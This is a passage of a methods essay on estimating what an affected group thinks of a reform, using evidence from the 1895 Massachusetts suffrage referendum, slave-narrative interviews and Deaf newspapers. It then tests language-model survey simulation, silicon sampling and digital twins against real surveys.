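The 96% yes vote among women is no better as an estimate of what women wanted. According to the account in Phelps, at least 575,000 women were eligible and 23,065 voted, a turnout of 4.0%. Many of the others would have had to register first, and the Lincoln Historical Society's history of women voters in one Massachusetts town puts registration at only 7% of eligible women. In 48 towns no woman voted yes. Primary Research's *Woman Suffrage in Massachusetts* explains that only citizens who could read and write had the school vote, so the eligible women did not include all women in the state.

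If we assume nothing about the women who did not vote, support among eligible women could have been anywhere from 3.9% to 99.9%. To choose a figure within that range, a researcher has to assume how much more likely supporters were to vote than other eligible women. Each row of this table is consistent with the official vote count.

| True support among eligible women | Share of supporters who voted | Share of everyone else who voted |
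|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.3% | 0.19% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 0.30% |
| 80% | 4.8% | 0.75% |

Opponents had strong reasons to stay away, so the first row may be less extreme than it looks. A woman who thought women should not vote had to register as a voter to object. Organised opponents also asked women to abstain, and declared beforehand that women's silence would mean "opposition or indifference", as the National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* recounts. Some supporters stayed away too. The Acton Historical Society notes that some suffragists called for a boycott because the result would not be binding. The vote therefore can't show which row is closest to the truth.

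### How the two sides read the silence

Suffragists pointed out that 96% of the women who voted had voted yes. The opposing argument, given in Phelps, was that more than 96% of eligible women had not voted yes, and so either preferred things as they were or did not care. Both figures are correct, but the second argument requires counting every woman who was ill, unregistered, unaware of the vote or boycotting it as unsupportive. It also groups women who opposed the reform with women who did not care.

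The Woman's Journal item was more careful. It conceded that most women were indifferent, but argued that a large majority of those with a lively interest in the question wanted to vote. The concession is believable because it weakened the journal's own case. The rest of the argument holds only if interested opponents were as ready to vote as interested supporters, which is doubtful after a campaign urging them not to vote.

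Twenty years later, in the introduction to *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, Bernbaum (1916) claimed that nine in ten Massachusetts women did not want the vote. He started from suffragists' own claims about their numbers, which he put at 5% to 10% of the state's women, and counted all the others as opponents. But an essay in his book gives the Anti-Suffrage Association 36,761 women members, also a small fraction of the state's women, and that doesn't show that all the rest were suffragists. Bernbaum also emphasized that suffragists had opposed a 1913 bill to let women vote on the question again, which he attributed to fear of the result. That may be true, but suffragists had also learned in 1895 that their opponents would count every absent woman as an opponent of suffrage.

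In *Women Do Not Want It* (Blackwell, 1912), the suffragist Alice Stone Blackwell argued that the indifference of most women didn't matter. She listed earlier changes, such as married women's property rights and women's colleges, that a persistent few had won while most women were indifferent or hostile, and she said everyone approved of them afterwards. Her examples are a reason to doubt that a group's present view of a reform predicts its view after living with it. But she listed only successes. American campaigners also won national prohibition of alcohol in 1919, and it became so unpopular that the country repealed it in 1933.

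### Counting signatures on the same question

Petitions offer another measure of support. In *Objections to Woman Suffrage Answered*, a leaflet of March 1896, Henry Blackwell reported that more than 21,000 Massachusetts citizens had petitioned for suffrage within six months and more than 50,000 others in earlier years. He did not say how many of the signers were women, so the closeness of the first number to the 22,204 women who voted yes means little. If half of the 71,000 signers were women who still lived in the state and still supported suffrage, there were about 35,500 such women, and many of them would have stayed at home on election day. A researcher with the original petitions could test this by matching the names to local voting lists.

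The ratio of supporters to opponents also depends on how they are counted. The Woman's Journal item claimed that petitioners for suffrage always outnumbered petitioners against it by at least five to one, in Massachusetts and several other states. Among the women who voted in 1895, the ratio was 26 to one. Opponents had organised petitions since 1882, with men presenting them to legislators, but in 1895 they discouraged women from voting. Opponents would therefore have found it less embarrassing to sign a petition than to vote, which may explain part of the difference. Neither ratio estimates how opinion divided among all women.

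### Interviews with formerly enslaved people

Interviews can include people who never learned to write. In the late 1930s the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme that employed writers during the Depression, interviewed more than 2,300 people who had been enslaved. About two thirds were over 80. Someone who was 80 in 1937 had been about 8 when slavery ended. Many therefore described slavery from childhood memories and what their parents had told them.

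Most of the interviewers were white southerners. Segregation was still law in the South, many interviewees were very poor, and some hoped the interviewer could arrange a pension. Two interviews with Susan Hamlin in Charleston, South Carolina, show how these conditions could affect an answer. She told Jessie Butler, a white interviewer whom she apparently took for a welfare official, that her former owner had been a good man. She told Augustus Ladson, a Black interviewer, about brutal whippings and the screams of people whose relatives had just been sold.

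The historian John Blassingame argued in *Using the Testimony of Ex-Slaves* (1975) that formerly enslaved people spoke less freely to white interviewers, and that project staff had edited some accounts or removed passages. For *Slavery Remembered* (1979), Paul Escott coded the contents of interviews across the collection and found that people who spoke to Black interviewers gave less favourable accounts of their owners and of how they had been treated.

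The project did not assign interviewers at random, and Black interviewers worked mainly in a few states, including Virginia and Florida. Some of the difference Escott found could therefore reflect where people lived. Hamlin's two interviews avoid that problem because both are with the same person, though she is only one case. Together, Escott's finding and Hamlin's interviews are good evidence that many of the accounts are what Scott called a public transcript, recorded by its intended audience.

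A language model could label every one of these interviews correctly and still give a badly wrong total. Suppose 20% of people criticise their former owner to a white interviewer, 50% do so to a Black interviewer, and white interviewers conducted 90% of the interviews. The total would then be 23% critical. The researcher needs to record who asked the questions and report the results separately for each kind of interviewer. Even 50% might be too low, since people may also have held back from a Black stranger who worked for the government.

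The written interviews can also mislead a model, because the interviewers usually worked from notes and spelled the answers in a dialect that partly reflected their own ideas of how Black people spoke. A model whose output depends on dialect would be affected by the interviewer's spelling as well as the speaker's words.

### Deaf newspapers and speech-only schools

When a group runs its own newspaper, no outsider chooses the questions. Deaf Americans had many such papers when hearing educators tried to remove sign language from schools. In 1880 an international congress in Milan, where only one of the 164 delegates was deaf, declared speech superior to signs for teaching deaf children. Reformers such as Alexander Graham Bell argued that children who learned to speak and lip-read could join hearing society, while signing would keep them apart. Douglas Baynton's *Forbidden Signs* (1996) estimates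 that by the end of the First World War nearly 80% of deaf pupils in the United States had lessons without any sign language.

Writers in papers such as the *Deaf-Mutes' Journal* and the *Silent Worker* objected to speech-only teaching for decades. They defended sign language, reported on pupils who had left speech-only schools with little education, and complained that the experts had ignored deaf adults. Many of them had been through the schools and knew deaf people taught by each method, so their objections were informed. Like the women's protests that Mill cited, these objections show that not everyone in the group welcomed the reform, but they don't show what share opposed it.

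Contributors to Deaf newspapers wrote fluent English, and many had been educated in sign. People who did well in speech-only schools may have had less to do with these papers. Black Deaf people, whom southern states sent to separate schools, seldom appeared in them. Schools published some of the papers, including the *Silent Worker*, and a hearing superintendent could interfere with what Deaf staff printed. In a school paper, criticism of speech-only teaching is therefore better evidence of the writer's opinion than praise is, and a lack of criticism is poor evidence of consent.

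A researcher who labels these papers automatically would also have to word the proposal carefully. Many Deaf leaders supported the "combined system", in which schools taught speech to pupils who could benefit from it and used signs as well. These writers were therefore in favour of "teaching deaf children to speak" but against "teaching deaf children only through speech".

Some of the best evidence is on film, where a search of digitised newspapers would not find it. From 1910 the National Association of the Deaf filmed leading signers, and in a 1913 film the association's former president, George Veditz, used sign language to condemn the attack on it.

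### Filling gaps in old surveys

For more recent decades, researchers can try to predict answers missing from surveys. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) did this with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about social issues since 1972. It used 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions, with each answer reduced to one of two options, such as agree or disagree.

Their system represents each question, respondent and survey year as a list of numbers. The language model Alpaca-7B produces each question's numbers from its wording, so questions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system learns each respondent's numbers from that person's other answers, and each year's numbers from how people answered that year. It then combines the three lists to calculate the probability that a particular person would have agreed with a particular statement.

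To test the system, Kim and Lee hid answers they already had and compared the system's predictions with them. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen person who agreed a higher score than a randomly chosen person who disagreed. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Task | What the system could not see | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped answers | Some people's answers to a question | 0.868 |
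| Missing years | Everyone's answers to a question in some years | 0.862 |
| Questions never asked | Everyone's answers to a question in every year | 0.701 |

An older method that finds patterns in the answers without using the question's wording scored 0.856 on skipped answers and 0.807 on missing years. The language model therefore improved predictions very little for skipped answers and by a useful amount for missing years. The years before the survey first asked a question matter most to a historian, and for those the AUC was 0.842.

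A system can have a high AUC and still misestimate a group's opinion. If it overestimated everyone's support for a reform by 15 points, it would still rank people in the same order, so the AUC would not change. To estimate national totals, Kim and Lee combined the predictions using survey weights, then corrected for a bias that is largest when nearly everyone agrees or disagrees. They also compared the totals with other organisations' polls from years when the General Social Survey did not ask the question, and report strong performance. This makes the method a reasonable way to estimate when national support for a reform such as same-sex marriage began to rise.

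Opinion is harder to estimate for an affected group. The survey averaged about 2,100 respondents each time, so a group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 42 respondents. If no survey ever asked about the reform, the researcher has to rely on the weakest of the three results. Larger models may do better, since Alpaca-7B is small by current standards and the two even smaller language models that Kim and Lee tried on never-asked questions scored 0.661 and 0.573. But even a much better model would need the respondents' answers to other questions, and nobody collected such answers from the women of 1895.

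### Later opinions inside a modern model

A researcher could instead tell a chatbot to answer as a Massachusetts woman in 1895. The problem is leakage, meaning that information from after the period influences the answer. The model has learned from more than a century of writing by people who knew that women won the vote and mostly approved. It may imitate the style of the 1890s but express later opinions. It was probably also trained on accounts of the referendum, so if it produced 96% support, it might be repeating the published result.

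Kim and Lee warn that recent text in a model's training data could make its predictions of past opinion less accurate. Their own design limits this risk because the language model only interprets the questions, and the opinions come from answers people gave at the time. Recent text could still affect the predictions, since Alpaca-7B learned what the words in a 1970s question mean largely from text written much later.

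The more thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed in 2024 that psychologists use such models to study the mentality of past societies. Researchers at the University of Zurich and their collaborators have since built Ranke-4B, a series of models whose training text ends in different years, including 1913 and 1929. The 1913 version's training text should contain nothing about the First World War or the constitutional amendment that gave American women the vote in 1920.

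Keeping later text out is difficult. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date, and old books are reprinted with new introductions. The account of the 1895 vote survives in a book from 1910, and one digitised copy opens with a notice from 2007. Developers also need sample conversations to teach a model to answer questions, and these can bring in present-day attitudes if people today or a modern chatbot wrote them. A simple test is to ask the model about events and inventions from after the cut-off date. If it can describe them, later text has got in, but a model that can't describe them may still have picked up later attitudes.

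Even perfectly dated text comes from people who could write and get published. A model trained on what Massachusetts printed up to 1895 would learn the arguments of Henry Blackwell and the remonstrants in detail. It would learn much less about the 550,000 eligible women who did not vote, and less still about women who could not read. If a researcher asked it to answer as an illiterate mill worker, it would draw mostly on what educated people had written about mill workers. Reweighting the simulated women by occupation would correct the mill workers' share of the total, but it would not bring their answers any closer to what real mill workers thought.

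The referendum offers a partial test of such a model. A researcher could train one on text up to 1894 and have it predict how men voted in each of the state's 353 cities and towns. About half of eligible men answered the question, so their votes are a fairly demanding benchmark. Accurate predictions would show that the model has some ability to estimate the opinions of men who voted. Its estimates for women could be checked only against the votes of the 4% who went to the polls.

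## Simulating respondents with a language model

Researchers can also estimate what a living group thinks by having a language model fill in the questionnaire, instead of using posts and archives. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named this method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*, and later studies treat their procedure as the standard one.

### The procedure

The invented law on hospital interpreters can serve as the example again. Silicon sampling has five steps:

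1. **Draw profiles.** The researcher takes a random sample of records from a census or survey of Deaf people. Using whole records keeps realistic combinations of age, education and language, which drawing each characteristic separately would not.
2. **Write each profile as a prompt.** Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person, as if the respondent were speaking.
3. **Ask the question.** The wording and the answer options should match the reference survey.
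4. **Record the result.** This can be the answer the model gives or the probability it assigns to each option.
5. **Weight the results.** Each kind of person should count in proportion to their share of the group.

A short prompt might read:

> I am a 58-year-old woman and I live in Leeds. I was born deaf, and British Sign Language is my first language. I left school at 16 and work in a bakery. A survey asked me whether the law should require hospitals to provide a sign language interpreter for every Deaf patient who asks for one. The choices were "yes", "no", "it doesn't matter to me" and "I don't know". I chose

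In a third version of step 4, the model answers in its own words, and software converts the text to a point on a scale by comparing it with sample statements. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test of this on 57 surveys about personal-care products. The simulated answers ranked the products by how willing people were to buy them about 90% as reliably as a repeat of the human survey would have.

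Steps 4 and 5 amount to poststratification, with the model's probabilities in place of the support measured among people who post:

estimated support = sum over all profiles of (profile's share of the group × model's probability of "yes").

The weights correct how much each kind of person counts, but the probabilities come entirely from the model. Argyle and colleagues write that the method works only if the model gets these probabilities right. They use "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how closely the model matches real people, and say researchers have to establish it for each subject and group.

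### Simulated voters

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3 against the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. For each respondent, they wrote a profile giving race, gender, age, political views, party, church attendance and a few other characteristics. They recorded the probability GPT-3 assigned to each candidate's name after a phrase such as "In 2016, I voted for". The table shows the Republican share of the two-party vote.

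| Election | Survey | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% |

No estimate is off by more than 6 points, which is remarkable for a model not trained to answer surveys. But between 2016 and 2020, the Republican share fell by 6.5 points in the survey and rose by 4 points in the simulation. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so 2020 is the only one of the three elections whose result the text could not have included. The 2020 profiles also lacked two characteristics, which may have contributed to the error.

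GPT-3 correctly predicted the votes of 85% to 89% of individual respondents, depending on the year. Much of this accuracy came from including their party in the profile. The model correctly predicted the votes of 97% of strong partisans but only 53% to 62% of people who leaned towards neither party, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Deaf people's views on an interpreter law may have little to do with party, and a researcher may not know of another characteristic that predicts those views as well as party predicts votes.

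### Adding earlier answers and interviews

More information about each person should improve the simulation. In another test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven survey questions and had it predict the twelfth. The relationships between answers were about as strong as in the real survey.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built digital twins, which are simulated respondents each representing one real person. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. A language model received different kinds of information about each person and predicted their answers to 150 of the survey's questions. The team withheld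 the tested answers from the model and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview.

*Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* reports that in the best-known result, from the study's original version, the twins' accuracy was 85% of the participants' own consistency over two weeks. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

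| Information used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (always choosing the sample's most common answer) | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing by the 79.5% puts the figures on the same scale as the 85%. Twins built from interviews then reach 87%, and those built from interviews and survey answers reach 92%. On the same scale, always choosing the most common answer reaches 75%, and using a demographic profile reaches only 76%. So demographic profiles give the model almost no information about how individuals differ, while interviews give it a good deal.

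Estimates for the whole sample improved too. The simulated average for a question was typically 0.31 standard deviations from the real one with demographic profiles, and 0.16 with interviews and survey answers. For a yes/no question that divides people evenly, these gaps would be about 15 and 8 percentage points. An error of 8 points is still larger than the margin of error of a random survey of 200 people.

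Other tests of digital twins have been less favourable. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they represented.

Twins are also expensive. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview, surveys and experiments. A researcher who interviews a Deaf person for two hours can also ask about the interpreter law directly, so a collection of twins makes more sense if the researcher expects to study many later proposals. Shorter interviews may be enough, since keeping a random fifth of each transcript preserved about three quarters of the improvement over demographic profiles. But all the interviews were spoken and in English, so the study doesn't show whether the method works for people who sign.

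### Repeated answers and described distributions

Recording one answer per simulated person assumes that the model gives each answer about as often as real people who fit the same profile do, and this assumption often fails. If 60% of those people support the law, the model should answer "yes" in about 60 of 100 repeats. A model that always gives the more likely answer would answer "yes" all 100 times, overstating support by 40 percentage points.

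*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that GPT-4o tends to repeat one answer, even when told to choose at random. Told to choose option A with a probability of 70% and option B with 30%, it chose A in all 200 attempts. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of attempts. Jang, Kim and Lee also asked it opinion questions from Pew surveys in the role of people with given characteristics, repeating each combination of person and question 50 times. In 57% of the combinations, it gave the same answer every time.

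The model did better when Jang and colleagues asked it, in a single request, what percentage of the population would choose each answer, instead of having it simulate individual people. They measured the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If a survey finds 40% for and 60% against, and a simulation gives 70% and 30%, the distance is ½ × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30, meaning that 30% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the survey. Across 100 Pew questions, the average distance was 0.46 for simulated individuals and 0.22 for the direct request. Matching the simulated people's characteristics to those of Pew's actual respondents did not help.

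The likely cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Jang and colleagues compared three small models before and after this training, and the trained versions were worse at producing answers in requested proportions. In a fourth model family, whose developers had released a copy from each stage, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 to 0.44. Jang and colleagues point out that if training rewards single answers, the best strategy is to repeat the best one. The model may still have learned how opinions vary, even though its individual answers no longer reflect that variation.

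Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, is not enough. A model gives each option a score, and the ratio between the probabilities of the top two options is

e^(difference in scores / temperature).

In some of the tests the difference was about 14. This makes the first option over a million times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 times as likely at the maximum setting of 2. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

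Researchers who need individual simulated answers can randomize the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the profile. This reduced the average distance from 0.46 to 0.36, which is still larger than with the direct request. To estimate the group's total, researchers can ask for the distribution within each subgroup and weight the results as in step 5.

Another improvement, developed by Nicole Meister and colleagues, is to show the model how a group answered a related question (Miller, 2025, *Social Science Moves In Silico*). When a model was shown Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on drunk driving or religion, its estimates of their views on the morality of drinking alcohol came closer to their real answers. For the interpreter law, the researcher could supply Deaf people's answers about interpreters in schools, if a survey has collected them.

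The direct request is the better default, but an average distance of 0.22 is large. On a yes/no question, it would mean an error of 22 percentage points. Some of the accuracy may come from Pew results in the model's training data, and those results would not help with a question nobody has asked. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the description in advance for a new population without survey data.

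GPT-4o is an old model, but five other families of assistant models also favoured certain numbers when asked for random ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quick and a slow version of silicon sampling on the newer GPT-5.4. The quick version did at least as well as the slow one, but the results of both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

### Fine-tuning on past surveys

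A researcher can also train the model further on real survey results. SubPOP, a dataset built for this purpose, contains 3,229 questions from Pew's panel with the distribution of answers in each of 22 subgroups. During training, the model sees a question and a subgroup, and an automatic procedure adjusts it to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real shares p and the model's probabilities q:

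sum over all answers of p × ln(p/q).

If 40% of a subgroup answers yes to a yes/no question, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% has a divergence of 0.38. The divergence falls to 0.005 at 45% and to zero at 40%. This kind of training rewards the model for getting the proportions right rather than for finding a single best answer.

In the SubPOP study, the training carried over to new surveys and subgroups. A later test by Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, was much less encouraging. It compared four methods on three questions about people's daily calorie intake, their standard of living compared to their parents', and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The table shows the gap between the simulated and real averages as a percentage of the real average.

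| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 24% |
| Fine-tuning on earlier rounds of the same survey | 35% |
| Prompt with a description based on earlier answers | 51% |
| Prompt with a demographic profile | 56% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86% |

The baseline was random answers for the two opinion questions and people's reports from the previous day for calories. So on average, all four methods did worse than predictions that needed no language model. But three questions are too few to rank the methods reliably, and there is little reason to expect a model trained on SubPOP's opinion questions to estimate calories well. Krsteski and colleagues also used only small models. Still, the results show that a researcher cannot assume training on past surveys will help with a new subject.

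Park and colleagues had better results with fine-tuning. An open model trained on other participants' interviews and answers predicted 75.2% of answers correctly, the highest figure in their study apart from the participants' own consistency. Training the same model on demographic profiles instead of interviews lowered this to 62.2%. But the training data included other people's answers to the questions the model had to predict, so a researcher could apply this method to the interpreter law only after surveying some people about it.

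### Predicting the results of experiments

Some of the strongest evidence for simulation comes from predicting the results of experiments. Miller describes a project in which Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to 476 treatments from earlier studies. A treatment might be a text or short video about vaccines, and its effect is the difference in opinion between people who saw it and people who did not. Predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and the predictions were as accurate as those of human experts. They were equally accurate for studies published after GPT-4's training, so the accuracy was not just due to results in the training data.

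This is impressive, but a model can predict an effect correctly and still be wrong about the level of support. Suppose a Deaf patient's story raises real support for the interpreter law from 40% to 45%. A model that simulates a rise from 65% to 70% predicts the effect perfectly but overestimates support by 25 points. Correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. In Park and colleagues' study, twins built from interviews and survey answers predicted the effects in five experiments with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made them about five times too large.

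None of the favourable studies directly tests what a minority thinks of a disputed reform. Argyle and colleagues predicted votes in a national sample, Park and colleagues predicted answers to standard questions from a cross-section of American adults, and Hewitt's team predicted average effects among Americans as a whole. A group that makes up 2% of such a sample has little influence on the result, since a model could be wrong about every member and lose only 2 percentage points of accuracy. The topics were also easier, because elections and the General Social Survey have produced decades of published results and commentary, while a small group's dispute over a reform may have left very little text for a model to learn from. Accuracy within subgroups therefore needs to be tested separately.

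### How much the prompt matters

Changing the order of the facts in a respondent's profile can change the model's predictions. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict what 200 respondents to a large American political survey thought of 30 policies. They repeated this 100 times, each time putting the same demographic and political facts in a different random order.

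The gap between the highest and lowest estimates of support ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the policy. Estimated support for cutting police spending ranged from 36% to 52%, so the order a researcher happened to use could determine whether they reported a majority in favour or nearly two thirds against. Most runs were much closer together, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 4 points, and some of the variation may be ordinary randomness in the model's answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, and newer models may give more consistent estimates, but researchers should check this.

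A profile's contents can matter even more than their order. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites Wang's study of European survey data, in which adding a person's country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on party and much less on other characteristics. If a profile for the interpreter law mentions party, the model may therefore give party far more influence than it has among Deaf people.

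Researchers also choose the model, its temperature and how it answers rating-scale questions. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how such choices affect the match between simulated and human data. With so many options, a researcher could try different settings until the simulation supports the conclusion they want. Researchers should fix the prompt and settings before seeing any results, put the facts in a different random order for each simulated person, and report how much the estimate changes under other reasonable choices.

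### A measurement or a forecast

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, asks whether a poll is a measurement or a forecast. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists and can be quantified, while a forecast predicts a future outcome. Recht considers the number of ballots a candidate will receive much more real than the percentage of people who would vote for the candidate today. Polls serve both purposes, and pollsters adjust their results with predictive models, so even an ordinary poll does not purely record what people said.

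A simulation alone can't measure a group's support for a reform. When Deaf people change their minds about the interpreter law, their survey answers can change too. A simulation would keep giving the same result unless someone retrained the model or added news of the change to the prompt. It could contribute to a measurement only if combined with answers from members of the group.

A more modest use of a simulation is to forecast what a reference survey would find. Recht sees nothing wrong with using a model for this, noting that many experts predict elections from economic growth and presidential approval without talking to voters. The researcher would publish a forecast such as "a survey this month would find that 48% of Deaf adults support the law", and a later survey could prove it wrong. But trust in a forecasting method depends on its record, and while elections test forecasts regularly,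 a small group may go years without a survey on any reform.

Recht also doubts that it makes sense to simulate "a person with demographics". He complains that models treat all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog as if they would answer alike, and asks whether the model or the questions people give it cause this. Both probably contribute, since assistant models vary their answers too little even when asked for variety, and they distinguish people better when the prompt contains more than demographics.

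Simulated respondents can also help researchers draft survey questions, which doesn't require the simulation to measure or forecast opinion. Argyle and colleagues suggest trying out question wordings on simulated people before paying for real interviews, and one of their studies cost $29 to run. If the simulated answers include the objection that patients would have to pay under the interpreter law, the researcher can ask a few Deaf people whether they read the question that way too, and reword it before the survey begins if they do. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, note that researchers still have little guidance on when simulations support valid conclusions about people. A misleading simulation does much less harm at the drafting stage, because members of the group still answer the final question themselves.

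## Testing simulated groups against real ones

A simulation can be accurate for the public as a whole but wrong about the affected group, or accurate for that group but wrong about its subgroups. Researchers therefore need to compare real and simulated people on five measures: the overall share of supporters, the affected group's share, the gap between groups, the spread of opinion within a group, and the combinations of answers that individuals give. Each test needs a baseline, a simple prediction that the simulation has to beat. A simulation that is off by 8 percentage points is useful if the baseline is off by 20, but not if the baseline is off by only 5.

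Invented numbers for the interpreter law show why one test is not enough. Suppose half of Deaf adults are under 50.

| Support for the law | Under 50 | 50 and over | All Deaf adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference survey | 55% | 45% | 50% |
| Simulation that exaggerates the gap | 85% | 15% | 50% |
| Simulation that reverses the gap | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Baseline: everyone gets the average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

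Both simulations and the baseline get the total exactly right. For each age group, the first simulation is off by 30 points, the second by 10 and the baseline by 5. The baseline is the most accurate for each age group, even though it contains no information about how the groups differ.

### The overall share

Accuracy on totals depends heavily on how researchers ask the model for its answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Given a demographic profile, the model either chose one answer or stated a probability for every option. The stated probabilities came much closer to the real results, as they had when Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o.

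Chen and colleagues measured the difference between simulated and human answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. On the American questions, the divergence averaged between 0.011 and 0.023 for stated probabilities, depending on the model, and between 0.056 and 0.090 for single answers. They describe the distributions with the lower figures as essentially the human distribution. But on a yes/no question that divides people evenly, a divergence of 0.011 corresponds to an error of about 12 points, enough to make a minority look like a majority.

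Other totals have been much worse. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used two surveys of Americans, one from Pew on economic inequality and one from the International Social Survey Programme on national identity. They gave eleven open models eight of each respondent's answers and had them predict the rest. The models' totals were off by 22 to 51 points, and adding a demographic profile improved the typical model by less than 1 point. An ordinary statistical model with the same information was off by about 2 points. That is a demanding baseline, because researchers can train a statistical model only on a question that other people have already answered.

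Simulating more people does not correct a model's errors about opinion, because the extra responses contain the same errors. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a system called THESEUS had an average error of 6.8 points with 500 simulated people and 6.7 with 5,000. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in showing that simulations are inaccurate.

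Simulation came out better in the same company's test on the 2026 midterm elections. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, synthetic data had a typical error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties in 14 races. That was slightly worse than the 6.4 points for same-day polling averages, which are a good baseline. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is only about 4 points in each party's share.

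### The affected group's share

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published a test of digital twins of its own survey panel. Each twin received one member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then filled in new questionnaires as that person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. A researcher who used such twins to find out whether Black Americans want a reform would therefore risk especially large errors.

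Errors for different groups can cancel out in the total. THESEUS was off by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but by only 6.6 for everyone together. Verasight found that its estimates for each party's supporters were pulled towards an even split, which produces opposite errors for Democrats and Republicans when the parties disagree.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. Ratto prompted the models to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers were less accurate than a baseline that gave every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for disadvantaged groups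 (people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities) than for other groups.

This is a bad result for the models, because the baseline assumes that groups don't differ at all. But the baseline is harder to beat than it sounds, because many groups are close to the average on many questions, and the average comes from real answers to the question, while the model has to predict them. A model can therefore do worse than the baseline because its estimate for the public as a whole is wrong, even if it correctly predicts how the groups differ.

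Suppose 50% of the public and 58% of Deaf adults support the interpreter law, but a model estimates 62% and 70%. The model gets the 8-point difference right, but its figure for Deaf adults is 12 points too high. Using the public's actual average as the estimate for Deaf adults would be only 8 points too low. Researchers should therefore test both the differences between groups and the level of support in each. Ratto tested both and found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, so misjudging the public as a whole cannot be their only problem.

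The baseline performed better, but it can still be a poor way to find out what a group wants. If 50% of the public and 80% of Deaf adults supported the law, the public's average would underestimate Deaf adults' support by 30 points. The error is largest when the affected group's view differs most from the public's, which is when an estimate would be most useful.

Newer models did better in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on recent opinion surveys. In 382 cases where a group's answers clearly differed from the national figure, these models got the direction of the difference right 79% to 83% of the time. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%, and a model built for the study scored 84%. The Claude models predicted exactly the national figure for 14% to 20% of the groups, and these predictions counted as half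 right. The models had apparently started from that figure, so they didn't have to estimate the country's opinion first. That could explain much of the contrast with Ratto's results.

A national figure will not always be available for a reform that affects a small group. Getting the direction right is also a lenient test. In the example of the two age groups, the simulation would pass even though it turned 55% and 45% into 85% and 15%.

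### The gap between groups

One way to measure whether a gap is too large is to calculate how much of the variation in people's answers their group membership explains. For two groups of equal size, with support p₁ and p₂ and average support p, the explained share is

((p₁ − p₂)/2)² / (p(1 − p)).

If two age groups of equal size support a reform at 55% and 45%, age explains 0.05²/0.25, or 1%, of the variance in opinion. Knowing someone's age then tells you almost nothing about their opinion. If a simulation exaggerates the split to 85% and 15%, age explains 0.35²/0.25, or 49%. Two people picked at random from the same age group would also agree 75% of the time instead of 51%. The simulation therefore makes each group too uniform and puts the groups too far apart, while total support stays at 50%.

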